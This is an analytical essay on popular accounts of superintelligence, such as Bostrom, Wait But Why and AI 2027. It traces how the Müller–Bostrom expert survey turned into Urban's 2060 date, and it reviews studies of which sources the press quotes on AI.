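# Popular long-form accounts of superintelligence: their sources, their accuracy and their effect on readers

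## What these accounts are and how a claim reaches the reader

Superintelligence usually means an AI that greatly exceeds human performance in almost every field. Researchers have argued about the idea since the 1960s, but most people who know of it first met it in a blog series, a magazine feature, a popular book or an online scenario. These long-form accounts explain advanced AI to non-specialists in several thousand words or more. Some reach very large audiences. The AI Futures Project counted almost a million visitors to one online scenario within a few weeks (*AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism*).

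### Basic terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI able to do most intellectual work about as well as a capable human, but writers differ on how capable it must be. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) cites forecasts for a machine that can carry out most human professions as well as a typical person. Tim Urban's blog Wait But Why sets a much higher bar, an AI at least as capable as a human "across the board". *AI Timelines and National Security* (Kannegieter, 2024) takes the term to cover complex knowledge work, and *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (The Star, 2025) calls it "a fuzzy term". Two writers who give different dates for AGI may therefore be forecasting different levels of capability.

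Superintelligence lies beyond that bar, and Urban distinguishes between speed and quality. A faster mind could do in five minutes what takes a person a decade. A better mind could do things no person could do in any length of time, just as a chimpanzee could not assemble an intricate model with custom tools even if its brain ran thousands of times faster.

The step from AGI to superintelligence is called the intelligence explosion. The mathematician I. J. Good described it in 1965, in a passage that Bostrom reprints. Good argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, a machine that could outdo any person at every such activity could design a better machine. That machine could design a better one still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called the first such machine the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how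 to keep it under control".

Bostrom wrote the speed of this process as a fraction:

rate of improvement = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power, the top of the fraction, is the effort that goes into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance, the bottom, is the difficulty of the next improvement. Once the system supplies most of the effort itself, optimization power grows with each improvement, and whether an explosion follows depends on recalcitrance. If improvements get harder as fast as the system gets better, there is no explosion. *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015), a journal review of Bostrom's book, collects several doubts about an explosion. The economist Robin Hanson held that intelligence is a bundle of many skills, with no single place to improve it. The researcher Katja Grace found little evidence that extra funding speeds a technology up.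 The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio thought that AI research might one day be stopped by growing complexity, a limit that human brains may also face.

Alignment is the work of making an AI's objectives match human values. According to *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), the computer scientist Stuart Russell regarded that match, more than intelligence itself, as the central challenge of advanced AI. Poor alignment makes loss of control more likely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines loss of control as AI systems coming to operate outside anyone's control, with control extremely costly or impossible to regain. According to the report, experts disagree about how likely this is and how severe it would be. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a comparably permanent loss of humanity's future.

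### Six accounts

Bill Gates and Elon Musk publicly recommended Bostrom's book, and about six months after it came out, Urban's two posts carried much of the same material to blog readers. A second wave came a decade later. Aschenbrenner (2024), a former OpenAI employee, wrote *Situational Awareness* in the belief that few people outside San Francisco understood what was coming. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, described the near future as a story with dated events. Yudkowsky and Soares (2025), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argued that nobody should build a superintelligence. Hao's *Empire of AI*, a sceptical history of OpenAI, is about the harm that the pursuit of AGI already does.

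| Account | Author | Form | Central claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Superintelligence*, 2014 | Bostrom, Oxford philosopher | University-press book | Building a superintelligence would by default probably end in catastrophe, so work on control should start early |
| Two posts, January 2015 | Tim Urban of Wait But Why | Illustrated blog series | Superintelligence could come within readers' lifetimes and bring either extinction or something like immortality |
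| *Situational Awareness*, June 2024 | Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI | Essay series, 165 pages as a PDF | AGI by 2027 is "strikingly plausible", superintelligence follows fast, and the US government will step in |
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | Kokotajlo and colleagues, forecasters and a blogger | Online scenario with two endings | Once AIs automate AI research, they could overtake all humans at all tasks within about a year |
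| *Empire of AI*, May 2025 | Hao, journalist | Reported book | The AGI race concentrates power in a few firms and consumes data, cheap labour, energy and water on a vast scale |
| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, September 2025 | Yudkowsky and Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute | Trade book | If anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods, everyone dies |

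These accounts draw on very different material. Before publishing, Kokotajlo and colleagues ran about 25 tabletop exercises, games in which players act out the decisions of the parties involved, and took comments from more than 100 people. Scott Alexander, the blogger on the team, then rewrote the text to make it engaging. Aschenbrenner says in one sentence that his series draws on public information, his own ideas, general knowledge of the field, and "SF-gossip", meaning talk around San Francisco. Since that sentence covers the whole series, a reader cannot tell which claims came from gossip. Hao interviewed around 260 people, according to Wikipedia's article on *Empire of AI*. Yudkowsky and Soares offer theory, evidence and one possible extinction scenario. Bostrom also argues mostly from theory, and Brundage found the result "highly tentative and caveated".

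### From researcher to reader

A claim about superintelligence usually reaches the reader through several writers. It starts with a researcher or a survey of researchers, then appears in a book, a blog post explaining the book, and a news article about the blog post. Each writer chooses which sources to use and condenses them, and may drop caveats or add guesses.

Selection starts before anyone writes. In *forecasts vs. fiction*, an interview by the journalist Jasmine Sun on jasmi.news, Daniel Kokotajlo said that dozens of people could have matched an earlier forecast of his but were busy building AI or trying to make it safe. Sun replied that she thought much of journalism and policy depends on "who is willing to pick up the phone".

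Urban wrote in his posts that over three quarters of the experts fell into two sub-camps, one confident about superintelligence and one anxious. This fraction is his own tally of the opinions he came across while reading, though it looks like a survey result. The tally likely overrepresents those two camps, because people who write at length about superintelligence mostly take it seriously already.

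Some scholars think the same filter shapes all public talk about AI. Chubb, Reed and Cowling (2022), in *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, interviewed 25 academics in the summer of 2020. The interviewees complained that the best-known stories cast AI either as a threat or as a cure-all, and they blamed media, science fiction and big technology companies that profit from attention. These interviews are evidence of what scholars believe, but Chubb and her co-authors acknowledge that they did not study the stories themselves. Their questions also assumed that some narratives dominate.

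Compression is easiest to see in news coverage. Axios (2024), in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"*, reduced about 50,000 words to ten takeaways. The article kept a warning that the essay relies on "lots of speculation and projection", but a list of takeaways has little room for the reasoning. Aschenbrenner reaches his date for AGI by adding up trends. Computing power and algorithmic efficiency each grow roughly threefold a year, and turning chatbots into agents adds more. In his intelligence explosion, AIs take over the research and make ten years of algorithmic progress, a hundred-thousandfold gain, in a year or less. Readers who doubt that the trends will hold, or that research would speed up so neatly, need to see those steps.

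Images can also simplify a claim. According to Brundage, Bostrom could not rule out a slow rise to superintelligence, though he wanted readers to take faster ones seriously. Urban draws a staircase on which a machine might need years for the first step above the chimpanzee, "perhaps only hours" for a later one, and seconds for whole flights after that. Urban hedges these times, but a reader who retells the passage will probably describe the staircase without the "perhaps".

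Sometimes the title alone leaves out the caveat. *AI 2027* is named after the year that Kokotajlo and his co-authors thought most likely for AGI. Their median, the year by which they gave AGI an even chance, was later, and in November 2025 they added a note to the site to prevent misunderstanding. The AI Futures Project explains the gap with an example in which a market crash, a war over Taiwan and public unrest each have a 30% chance. Each is less likely than not, so the single most likely story includes none of them. But if the three are independent, the chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%, and any of them could delay AGI. Kokotajlo's impression, which he shared with jasmi.news, is that some readers take the scenario as a statement of what will happen but most do not.

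Sometimes a caveat is missing because the author never held it, rather than because it was lost in retelling. Yudkowsky and Soares insist that their title is no exaggeration. *Book Review*, on Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, attributes their bluntness to sincere belief and a hunch that the public is tired of cautious phrasing. The fair question is whether their argument supports such certainty.

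Writers tend to guess where the format requires an answer. A dated story that runs past an election needs a president, so Kokotajlo's team asked people in Washington who would win in 2028. Nobody knew, and the team had Vice President Vance win. Kokotajlo advised listeners not to read much into it. Urban similarly added his own 20-year estimate to the median from a survey of AI researchers by Vincent Müller and Bostrom.

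Critics also misstate claims. In 2015 Brundage complained of opinion pieces that tried to debunk Musk and Gates by listing the limits of AI at the time. These pieces refuted a claim about timing that Bostrom had not made. He had allowed that highly intelligent systems might be decades away, and argued that making them safe is hard enough to justify starting early.

These writers also use, endorse and review one another's work. Bostrom took from Yudkowsky the idea that the gap in intelligence between a village idiot and Einstein is smaller than the gap between Einstein and a superintelligence. Urban drew on Bostrom and quoted Yudkowsky. Ten years later, Urban endorsed Yudkowsky and Soares' book on its publisher's page and discussed it with Soares at an online event for buyers. Alexander co-wrote one of the six accounts and reviewed another. A reader who finds the same argument in four places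 may therefore be reading the view of one small group, not four independent sources.

### Fact, reported opinion and forecast

These accounts mix three kinds of statement, often in one paragraph, and each kind has to be checked differently. Kokotajlo and colleagues open by noting that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have all predicted AGI within five years. In the same paragraph, they make their own prediction that superhuman AI will change the world more than the Industrial Revolution did.

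A checkable fact is one about the past or present that someone other than the author can verify from a record, such as what an executive said on a given day, what a contractor paid its workers or how much water a data centre used. Hao's book relies heavily on such facts. Her larger thesis, that a few companies have opened a new age of empire, is an interpretation. A fact-checker can test the facts that support it but cannot settle whether the thesis is right.

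A report of expert opinion should be checked for whether the expert said it and whether the chosen experts represent their field. The sentence about the three executives is accurate if they made those predictions, but it does not show what researchers outside companies that sell AI expect. The date of an opinion also matters. Bengio's remark about a wall of complexity comes from 2015. In 2025 he recommended *AI 2027* to readers, while adding that nobody has a crystal ball. The two remarks are compatible, since recommending a scenario is different from believing it, but quoting only one gives readers an incomplete picture of his views.

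A forecast cannot be checked until its date arrives. For 2026, Kokotajlo and his co-authors imagined a 30% rise in the stock market and a 10,000-person protest against AI in Washington, both of which readers can check once the year is over. One miss would prove little, because Kokotajlo calls the probability of exactly this scenario "extremely small". A better test scores many dated predictions by the same person. The team points to a scenario he wrote in 2021, which correctly predicted AI chip export controls and $100 million training runs but, they admit, got many things wrong. They chose which successes to cite, so an outsider's score would be stronger evidence. They have also accepted bets, including one for $100 with a sceptic who doubts that AI will reach their "superhuman coder" milestone by the end of 2028.

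The central forecast of Yudkowsky and Soares can't be scored this way, so readers can only weigh the argument for it. Testing it would require someone to build a superintelligence, and if the forecast is right, nobody would survive to record the result.

Each kind of evidence about these accounts has limits. Tracing one claim from its origin to a blog post shows where a caveat was dropped, but not how often this happens. Content analysis, in which researchers sort many texts by fixed categories such as the employer of each person quoted, does measure frequency, but an account with a lopsided set of sources may still be right. Published corrections prove that errors got through, though an account without corrections may simply not have been checked. A close study of how one account was reviewed doesn't establish how others were, and funding records can reveal a tie without showing that it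 changed the text. To find out whether reading an account changes people's views, researchers need an experiment with a control group that does not receive the text, and even then they learn only about participants who read what an experimenter gave them. Surveys of real audiences cover people who chose the account themselves, many of whom may already have agreed with it. One commenter, for example, thanked the AI Futures Project for a piece that "hit exactly where my head's been at for the past two years".

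## One expert survey followed from questionnaire to blog post

Urban's second post on superintelligence gives 2060 as the median AI expert's most realistic date for its arrival. The date is based on a questionnaire that Bostrom and Vincent Müller, a philosopher who studies AI, ran in 2012 and 2013. They didn't ask anyone to name a year for superintelligence, so Urban calculated one from the answers to two other questions. The answers and his arithmetic are public, so anyone can check each step.

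### The questionnaire

In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) explain that familiar terms such as "artificial general intelligence" would have associated their survey with one camp, so they coined "high-level machine intelligence" for a machine that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of such a machine, assuming that science continued without major disruption. They then estimated the probability that superintelligence would follow within two years and within 30 years. They also divided 100% among five outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

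Müller and Bostrom invited 549 people from four groups and received 170 answers. The first group had attended a 2011 conference in Thessaloniki on the philosophy and theory of AI, which Müller organised. Its members were mostly theorists, often critical of large claims about progress. The second group had attended two AGI conferences in Oxford in December 2012, one organised by Müller and Bostrom and the other hosted by them. Its members mostly did technical work and thought the field should go back to pursuing general intelligence. The third group was the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, whose members are published researchers, and the fourth was the 100 most-cited living authors in AI.

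| Group | Answers | Year with a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (median) | Chance of superintelligence within 30 years after that (median) | Chance of an "extremely bad" outcome (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory conference | 43 of 88 (49%) | 2048 | 60% | 18% |
| AGI conferences | 72 of 111 (65%) | 2040 | 90% | 24% |
| Greek association | 26 of 250 (10%) | 2050 | 55% | 6% |
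| Most-cited authors | 29 of 100 (29%) | 2050 | 50% | 8% |
| All four, pooled | 170 of 549 (31%) | 2040 | 75% | 18% |

Participants in the conferences that Müller and Bostrom organised or hosted received 36% of the invitations but gave 115 of the 170 answers, or 68%. Participants in the AGI conferences alone gave 42%. The pooled median is therefore 2040, the same as the AGI group's, although the other groups' medians were 2048 or 2050.

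Pooling the groups has a larger effect on the answers about catastrophe. The mean probability of an "extremely bad" outcome, weighted by number of answers, was about 7% for the "technical" groups (the Greek association and the most-cited authors) and about 22% for the "theoretical" groups (the conference groups). Müller and Bostrom called this gap notable, but they pooled the answers in their abstract before later writers did the same. The abstract gives only the combined figure, a chance of about one in three that the outcome would be bad or extremely bad. Among the technical groups the chance was one in five.

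Müller and Bostrom acknowledged other weaknesses. Their letter to the most-cited authors warned that the questionnaire would "only reflect the actual views of researchers if we get nearly everybody" to answer, and 71 of those 100 did not. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and long-standing critic of AI who had been a keynote speaker in Thessaloniki, declined because he considered the questionnaire biased and any talk of imminent superintelligence misguided. To find out whether other sceptics had stayed away, Müller and Bostrom sent personal emails urging 28 randomly chosen non-respondents to take part, and three did. The two from the most-cited group expected high-level machine intelligence earlier than their group's median. This is slight evidence that sceptics were not more likely to stay away, but the sample is too small to settle the question.

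Müller and Bostrom counted anyone who belonged to several groups once in each, so the 170 answers may come from somewhat fewer people. They wrote that they aimed to "gauge the perception" and that readers should take the results with some grains of salt. Their summary gives the date as 2040 to 2050, a range that covers the estimates from all four groups.

### From 2040 to 2060

Urban's Wait But Why post reduced that range to a single year, 2040, and presented it as the experts' date for AGI, although his definition of AGI sets a higher bar than the one used in the survey. He also wrote that Müller and Bostrom had questioned "hundreds of AI experts at a series of conferences". Hundreds were invited, but fewer than 200 answered, and neither the Greek association nor the most-cited authors were recruited at conferences.

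He then wrote, based on the pooled 90% date of 2075, that the median respondent and over half of the group were almost certain AGI would arrive within a teenager's lifetime. But 28 of the 170 had ticked "never" for that question, and Müller and Bostrom left those answers out of the median. Half of the remaining 142 is 71 people, or 42% of everyone who answered. The share who were almost certain could be higher, since several people may have named exactly 2075 and a teenager in 2015 could live past that year, but the median does not show that it was more than half of all 170.

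Urban had two pooled figures for superintelligence, a 10% chance within two years of high-level machine intelligence and a 75% chance within 30 years. He guessed that the median respondent would have put the 50% point at 20 years, which is reasonable because a straight line between the two figures crosses 50% at about 19 years. He then added 20 years to 2040 and described the result, 2060, as the opinion "right in the center of the world of AI experts". He warned that the statistics were speculative and that the 20 years were a ballpark estimate.

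The same method gives 2080 for the most-cited authors. Their median date for high-level machine intelligence was 2050, and their median chance of superintelligence within 30 years of that was exactly 50%, so no interpolation is needed. For the AGI conferences, a straight line between their answers (15% within two years, 90% within 30) reaches 50% at about 15 years, which gives 2055. Urban's "center" is five years later than the AGI conferences' date and 20 years earlier than the most-cited authors' date.

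Adding medians is imprecise in any case, because the median of a sum is generally not the sum of the medians. Suppose that two waits follow one another, each with a 50% chance of ending within 30 years and the same chance of ending in every year. The chance that both are over after 60 years is about 40%, and it reaches 50% only after about 73 years. Long waits pull the total upwards because a wait can exceed its median by a century but can fall short of it by at most 30 years. The survey's answers are skewed in the same way. The pooled mean for the 50% date is 2081, 41 years after the median, because nobody could choose a year before 2012 and some chose years centuries ahead.

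The sum also combines medians that may come from different people. The median respondent on when high-level machine intelligence will arrive may not be the median respondent on what follows, and someone who expects the machine early may also expect superintelligence soon after it. The 2080 estimate is therefore as rough as the 2060 one, though the difference between them shows how much the result depends on which respondents one counts.

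Urban supported the 2040 date with a poll by the writer James Barrat, who had asked participants in an AGI conference when AGI would arrive. 42% said by 2030, another 25% said by 2050, and only 2% said never. Urban found this "pretty similar" to Müller and Bostrom's outcome. Mills reports in *AGI-11 survey*, a page on the research site AI Impacts, that Barrat ran the poll by email with Ben Goertzel, an AGI researcher, after the 2011 conference. Sixty people replied, out of more than 200 registrations, so the 2% who said never was one person. Each respondent used a personal definition of AGI. The respondents also came from the same conference series as the AGI group that dominated Müller and Bostrom's pooled figure, so the agreement between the two results is weak confirmation.

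A 2006 poll of 123 participants at a Dartmouth College conference for the fiftieth anniversary of AI research gave very different results. When asked the earliest that machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, 50 participants said more than 50 years and another 50 said never. Müller and Bostrom include these results in their paper, but they do not appear beside the figures in Urban's post. The Dartmouth question set a higher bar than "most human professions", so the two polls do not contradict each other outright.

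### Corrections and further slips

In May 2015, Luke Muehlhauser (2015) objected to the pooled number, among many other details, in *A reply to Wait But Why on machine superintelligence*. He then worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and agreed with most of what Urban had written. He pointed out that 2040 combines the answers of several groups, including people who were mostly not AI scientists, and recommended the most-cited authors' 2050 instead, though he added that the difference was not big. That is fair for the date of AGI, but the gap doubles once the 30-year question is included, and the pooled figure for catastrophe is more than twice that of the most-cited authors.

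Muehlhauser gave fuller reasons in October 2015 in *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?*, a report for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker. He argued that in most surveys of this kind, the respondents were mostly not AI scientists, were enthusiasts for human-level AI, or were not chosen by an objective rule. Only the survey of the most-cited authors avoided all three problems, but it had just 29 respondents, and their answers for the 50% date had a standard deviation of 110 years. Muehlhauser concluded that very little is known about the timing of human-level AI, and his 70% confidence interval ran from 10 to 120 years.

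A reader who took his advice could still have found the wrong dates. AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015), a list of a dozen such polls, gives the dates for the most-cited authors as 2022, 2040 and 2075, which are the pooled dates for all four groups. The correct dates are 2024, 2050 and 2070, as given in both the paper and PT-AI, the website where Müller and Bostrom posted their data. The rows for the other three groups are correct, so someone probably copied one line from the wrong place. AI Impacts now marks the page as out of date. On PT-AI, the five average probabilities for the impact of superintelligence add up to 110%, with "extremely bad" at 19%, whereas the paper's pooled column adds up to 100%.

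Later retellings introduced new errors. AIMultiple, a technology research site, wrote that 550 participants had answered the question, which is roughly the number invited. TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026) gave 2040 as the 50% date in a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, but the published figure is 2047. The article also called 2033 the median "expert" estimate, though that number comes from Metaculus, a forecasting website open to anyone.

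### The dispute of 2016

Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI, attacked the survey from the opposite direction in MIT Technology Review in September 2016. He argued that experts do not see superintelligence as a threat to humanity, and complained that Bostrom's main data on the arrival of human-level intelligence were opinion surveys. He also presented his own poll. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* records that the American Association for AI sent his single question to 193 of its fellows, who are honoured for sustained contributions to the field, and that 80 replied. The question quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when "we" would achieve it. Nobody chose the next ten years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years, and 25% chose never.

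Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Yale, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell replied in MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that Etzioni had not asked anyone about a threat. He had treated anything more than 25 years off as "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and inferred that the respondents were not worried. Russell himself had answered "more than 25 years" and was worried. Dafoe and Russell wrote that the same reasoning would let people ignore climate change. They also noted that more than half of the most-cited authors in Müller and Bostrom's survey had put the probability of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 15% or more.

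The two surveys agree on timing. Etzioni's 25-year cutoff fell in 2041, and the most-cited authors had given even odds of high-level machine intelligence, which falls short of superintelligence, by 2050. Someone who accepted Urban's date of 2060 would have ticked Etzioni's "more than 25 years", and so would someone who expected superintelligence in 2500. Etzioni had the better sample, with a defined professional group, a 41% response rate and nearly three times as many answers as the most-cited authors gave, but his question was too coarse to support his headline. The one real difference is that a quarter of his respondents said "never". Only 4% of Müller and Bostrom's respondents said so for the 50% date, but they were answering about a less capable machine.

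Etzioni's reply, dated 2 November 2016, conceded little on substance. He stood by the value of his data but apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. The magazine's author note gives Dafoe's post at Yale but omits that Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute described Dafoe as its research associate when it announced the article. This affiliation does not make the article's points about the poll any less valid.

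Dafoe and Russell also quoted Bostrom's view that the survey's medians gave too little weight to late arrival dates, a caveat missing from Urban's sum.

### Expert forecasts since then

Later surveys fixed the sampling problem by inviting everyone who had published at leading AI conferences. Katja Grace of AI Impacts ran the first in 2016 and received 352 responses, but the answers were still unstable. Scott Alexander reports in *Through a Glass Darkly* that the median date was 2061 for machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and 2138 for machines doing every occupation better and more cheaply. Grace had meant the questions as two ways of asking the same thing. Alexander's explanation is that most respondents had never thought about the matter in those terms and made up an answer on the spot.

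Forecasts for high-level machine intelligence also moved in both directions. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports a 2019 survey, found that newly contacted researchers gave a 50% chance of it arriving by 2060, while the 50% date among people who had also answered in 2016 moved from 2062 to 2076. In 2022 the median was again 2060. In late 2023, after ChatGPT appeared, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The date was now 2047, which *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes is a shift of 13 years in one year. A single survey's date also depends on how analysts combine the answers. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) describes two steps, fitting a curve to each person's answers and then merging the curves, and both require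 judgement.

The 2023 survey also included a question about catastrophe. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 1,321 researchers gave a median probability of 5% and a mean of 16.2% for human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Müller and Bostrom published means, so the mean is the fair comparison. It is twice the 8% given by the most-cited authors they surveyed and close to their pooled 18%, which looked inflated by conference-goers in 2013. The 2023 figure comes from a much broader group of researchers, though the wording differs and opinion may have changed in ten years.

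The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the answers a standing panel gave in April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and in that case expected it in 2050. Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events, said 2047. The Institute defines AGI as a system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the desk tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of a human.

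The year 2050 assumes that the 80% case comes true, so quoting it without that condition would mislead in the same way as Urban's 2060. Allowing for the other 20%, the overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%. The panel's conditional chance is 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, so that happens in about 2057. This is again arithmetic on medians, and only a rough guide.

*Introducing LEAP*, the Institute's own announcement of the panel, left out a condition when it reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. The experts had estimated what share of the panel would later say that the rapid scenario fitted best. After a reader objected, the Institute reworded the finding in its report.

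Forecasts on Metaculus are much earlier than the panel's. In February 2026 its users gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2033, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*. The forecast used a definition of AGI that requires robotic skills but not the ability to carry out long projects.

A sample skewed towards enthusiasts may still forecast better than a representative one. People who believe that a technology will advance tend to work on it, which biases them, but they also know the most about it. Since 2023, AI has repeatedly advanced faster than representative samples forecast. In a December 2024 survey of researchers who had published at top venues, the median date for AI to solve a famous open mathematics problem was about 2054, according to Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI's solution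 to one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven questions with a million-dollar reward each. Todd scored many forecasts from the preceding 18 months and found superforecasters the furthest behind and AI experts somewhat better but still too slow. This result favours his own 2025 argument that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, though he says his forecasts were also too slow.

The Forecasting Research Institute reached a similar view of its own panel. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected AI to reach 14% accuracy on a hard programming benchmark in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one set of the benchmark's problems soon after the survey closed. By contrast, the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that participants in a 2025 forecasting exercise mostly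 expected human-level AI early, and that their median forecast was about right on benchmarks. They underestimated revenue growth and overestimated public attention to AI.

Benchmarks and mathematics problems are not "most human professions", so these results don't prove that the AGI conferences' estimate of 2040 was right. They do suggest that it may prove more accurate than the most-cited authors' estimate of 2050, and that Bostrom may have been wrong to want more weight on late dates. Urban's sentence, however, was about what experts believed in 2013. Even if superintelligence arrives well before 2060, he presented the view of a few conferences as that of the whole field.

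## Studies of who is quoted on AI

Urban took his date for superintelligence from a survey in which most respondents had attended one of a few conferences. Content analysis can show how often writers rely on such narrow groups. The counts below cover newspapers, magazines and news sites but no blog series, books or scenarios, so they describe press coverage of AI rather than the long-form accounts themselves.

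### Counts from before ChatGPT

The older counts stop before chatbots made AI a daily news subject. Brennen and Nielsen's *An Industry-Led Debate*, published in 2018 by Oxford's Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism, analysed eight months of AI reporting in six British news outlets. According to the institute's summary, *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*, nearly 60% of articles were about companies' new products, announcements and initiatives, which ranged from running shoes to brain preservation. Elon Musk appeared in 12% of articles. A third of the sources came from industry, mostly chief executives and other senior managers. About 17% were academics, and government sources were a sixth as common as industry sources.

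The summary gives that third as a share of articles, while the Institute's later work gives it as a share of unique sources. The two measures differ because one article may quote an executive and two professors. On either measure, part of the imbalance comes from what counts as news, since a product launch has a date, a press release and a spokesperson, which a professor's doubts usually lack.

For the Reuters Institute's *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?* (2019), Brennen and three co-authors used Google Scholar to find the 150 most-cited AI specialists with university email addresses in Britain and the 150 most-cited in the United States. They then counted how often 34 British and 80 American outlets had named each of them between 1980 and September 2019. Ten academics received 77% of the mentions in Britain and ten received 70% in the United States, while more than half in each country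 received none. Academic citations made no measurable difference to how often the press named someone, but ties to companies did. The 16% of academics with an industry affiliation received 64.8% of the mentions but only 18.3% of the citations.

After allowing for citations, career length and other factors, the researchers estimated that an industry affiliation was associated with about 35 times as many mentions in Britain and 21 times as many in the United States. Unadjusted averages from the same data give between 8 and 11 times as many. The advantage is clear, but its size and cause are less certain. Company press offices work hard to get their researchers into the news, and one British journalist reported getting at least one email about AI every day. But companies were also hiring prominent academics, so some may have been famous before they had an industry affiliation.

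Canadian newspapers relied on a similarly small group. *News coverage of artificial intelligence reflects business and government hype* (Dandurand, McKelvey and Roberge, 2023) describes an analysis of coverage from 2012 to 2021 and interviews with journalists. Yoshua Bengio's name came up nearly 500 times in 344 articles. The most-cited critic, the physicist Stephen Hawking, was mentioned 71 times, and social scientists were conspicuously absent. One journalist asked who could be better to talk about AI than "the one who is actually making it".

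Dandurand and his co-authors class Bengio as an advocate of AI with a vested interest in its success. But by the time they published, he had signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development and had warned that AI could destabilise democracy. They treat the letter as one more way for researchers to steer public expectations. A reader could equally conclude that the label "advocate" was out of date. Any count that sorts people by opinion has this problem, because opinions can change during the period it covers.

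None of these studies tests whether articles that rely on different sources also differ in what they say. *Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) does, using 208 articles about AI published in the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal between July 2021 and June 2022. It classes a source as "invested" if that person, whether at a company or a university, had a stake in the AI product under discussion. Of the 52 articles that cited only invested people, 71% stressed benefits over costs, compared with 46% of the 115 that cited both invested people and others, and 12% of the 41 that cited no invested people.

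This association could run in either direction, because reporters also choose sources to suit the story they have planned, calling the maker for a product story and somebody else for a critical one. The group of 41 also includes articles with no cited source, which may be opinion columns. Journalists can also raise doubts themselves. Among articles that cited only invested people, 38% of those in the New York Times still stressed costs, compared with 7% in the Wall Street Journal.

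Vicsek and her co-authors also found that the terms "superintelligence" and "artificial general intelligence" almost never appeared, and that the few articles using them tended to criticise them as hype. So before ChatGPT, these three papers quoted people mainly on everyday AI products, and their choice of sources is weak evidence of whom a writer would consult on superintelligence.

### Counts since ChatGPT

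OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and coverage of AI surged. Later studies disagree about how far industry dominates that coverage. In *Who dominates the discourse on ChatGPT?*, Lüders, Promies and colleagues studied 905 articles about text-generating AI in ten German newspapers and magazines from November 2022 to April 2024. Software picked out personal names, and a human coder then sorted the people quoted. People commenting on the technology appeared 1,247 times. People from companies accounted for 30.1% of these appearances, people from science for 29.8%, and politicians and officials for 12%.

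Only 17% of the people appeared in more than one article. Musk led with 33 appearances, followed by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with 32. Coverage was far less concentrated than in the British and American results of 2019, but the two studies started from different lists. The Reuters Institute began with 300 academics, most of whom the press had never named, whereas Lüders and her colleagues counted only people who had appeared in articles.

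They also asked what kind of knowledge each person brought. Among people with some expertise in the technology, about 41% had practical skill in building AI, and most of these worked for AI or software companies. About 25%, including the novelist John Grisham, offered moral judgement. Only about 20% studied how the technology works and where it fails. People from universities appeared as often as people from companies, but many of the academics spoke about consequences and ethics, so independent explanations of the technology were scarcer than the equal counts suggest.

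These categories are harder to apply than "works for a company". Researchers check such coding by having a second person repeat part of it and calculating Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. By convention, firm conclusions need at least 0.8. The coding of expertise scored below that, and Lüders and her colleagues call conclusions from it tentative.

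Barakat (2024), in *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence*, found a much stronger tilt toward industry in a sample of New York Times articles from January to March 2024. Of the people quoted, 67% worked in commercial technology. Of the people mentioned, 61% worked in commercial technology and 3.5% came from civil society groups. Barakat noticed that the newspaper called people from industry "AI experts" but described a Berkeley professor as an "outside expert". She works for The Maybe, a firm concerned with the politics of technology, and she reports neither the number of articles nor any check on the coding. The contrast with Germany may also be partly due to geography, since the largest AI companies are American and their executives are domestic news for the Times.

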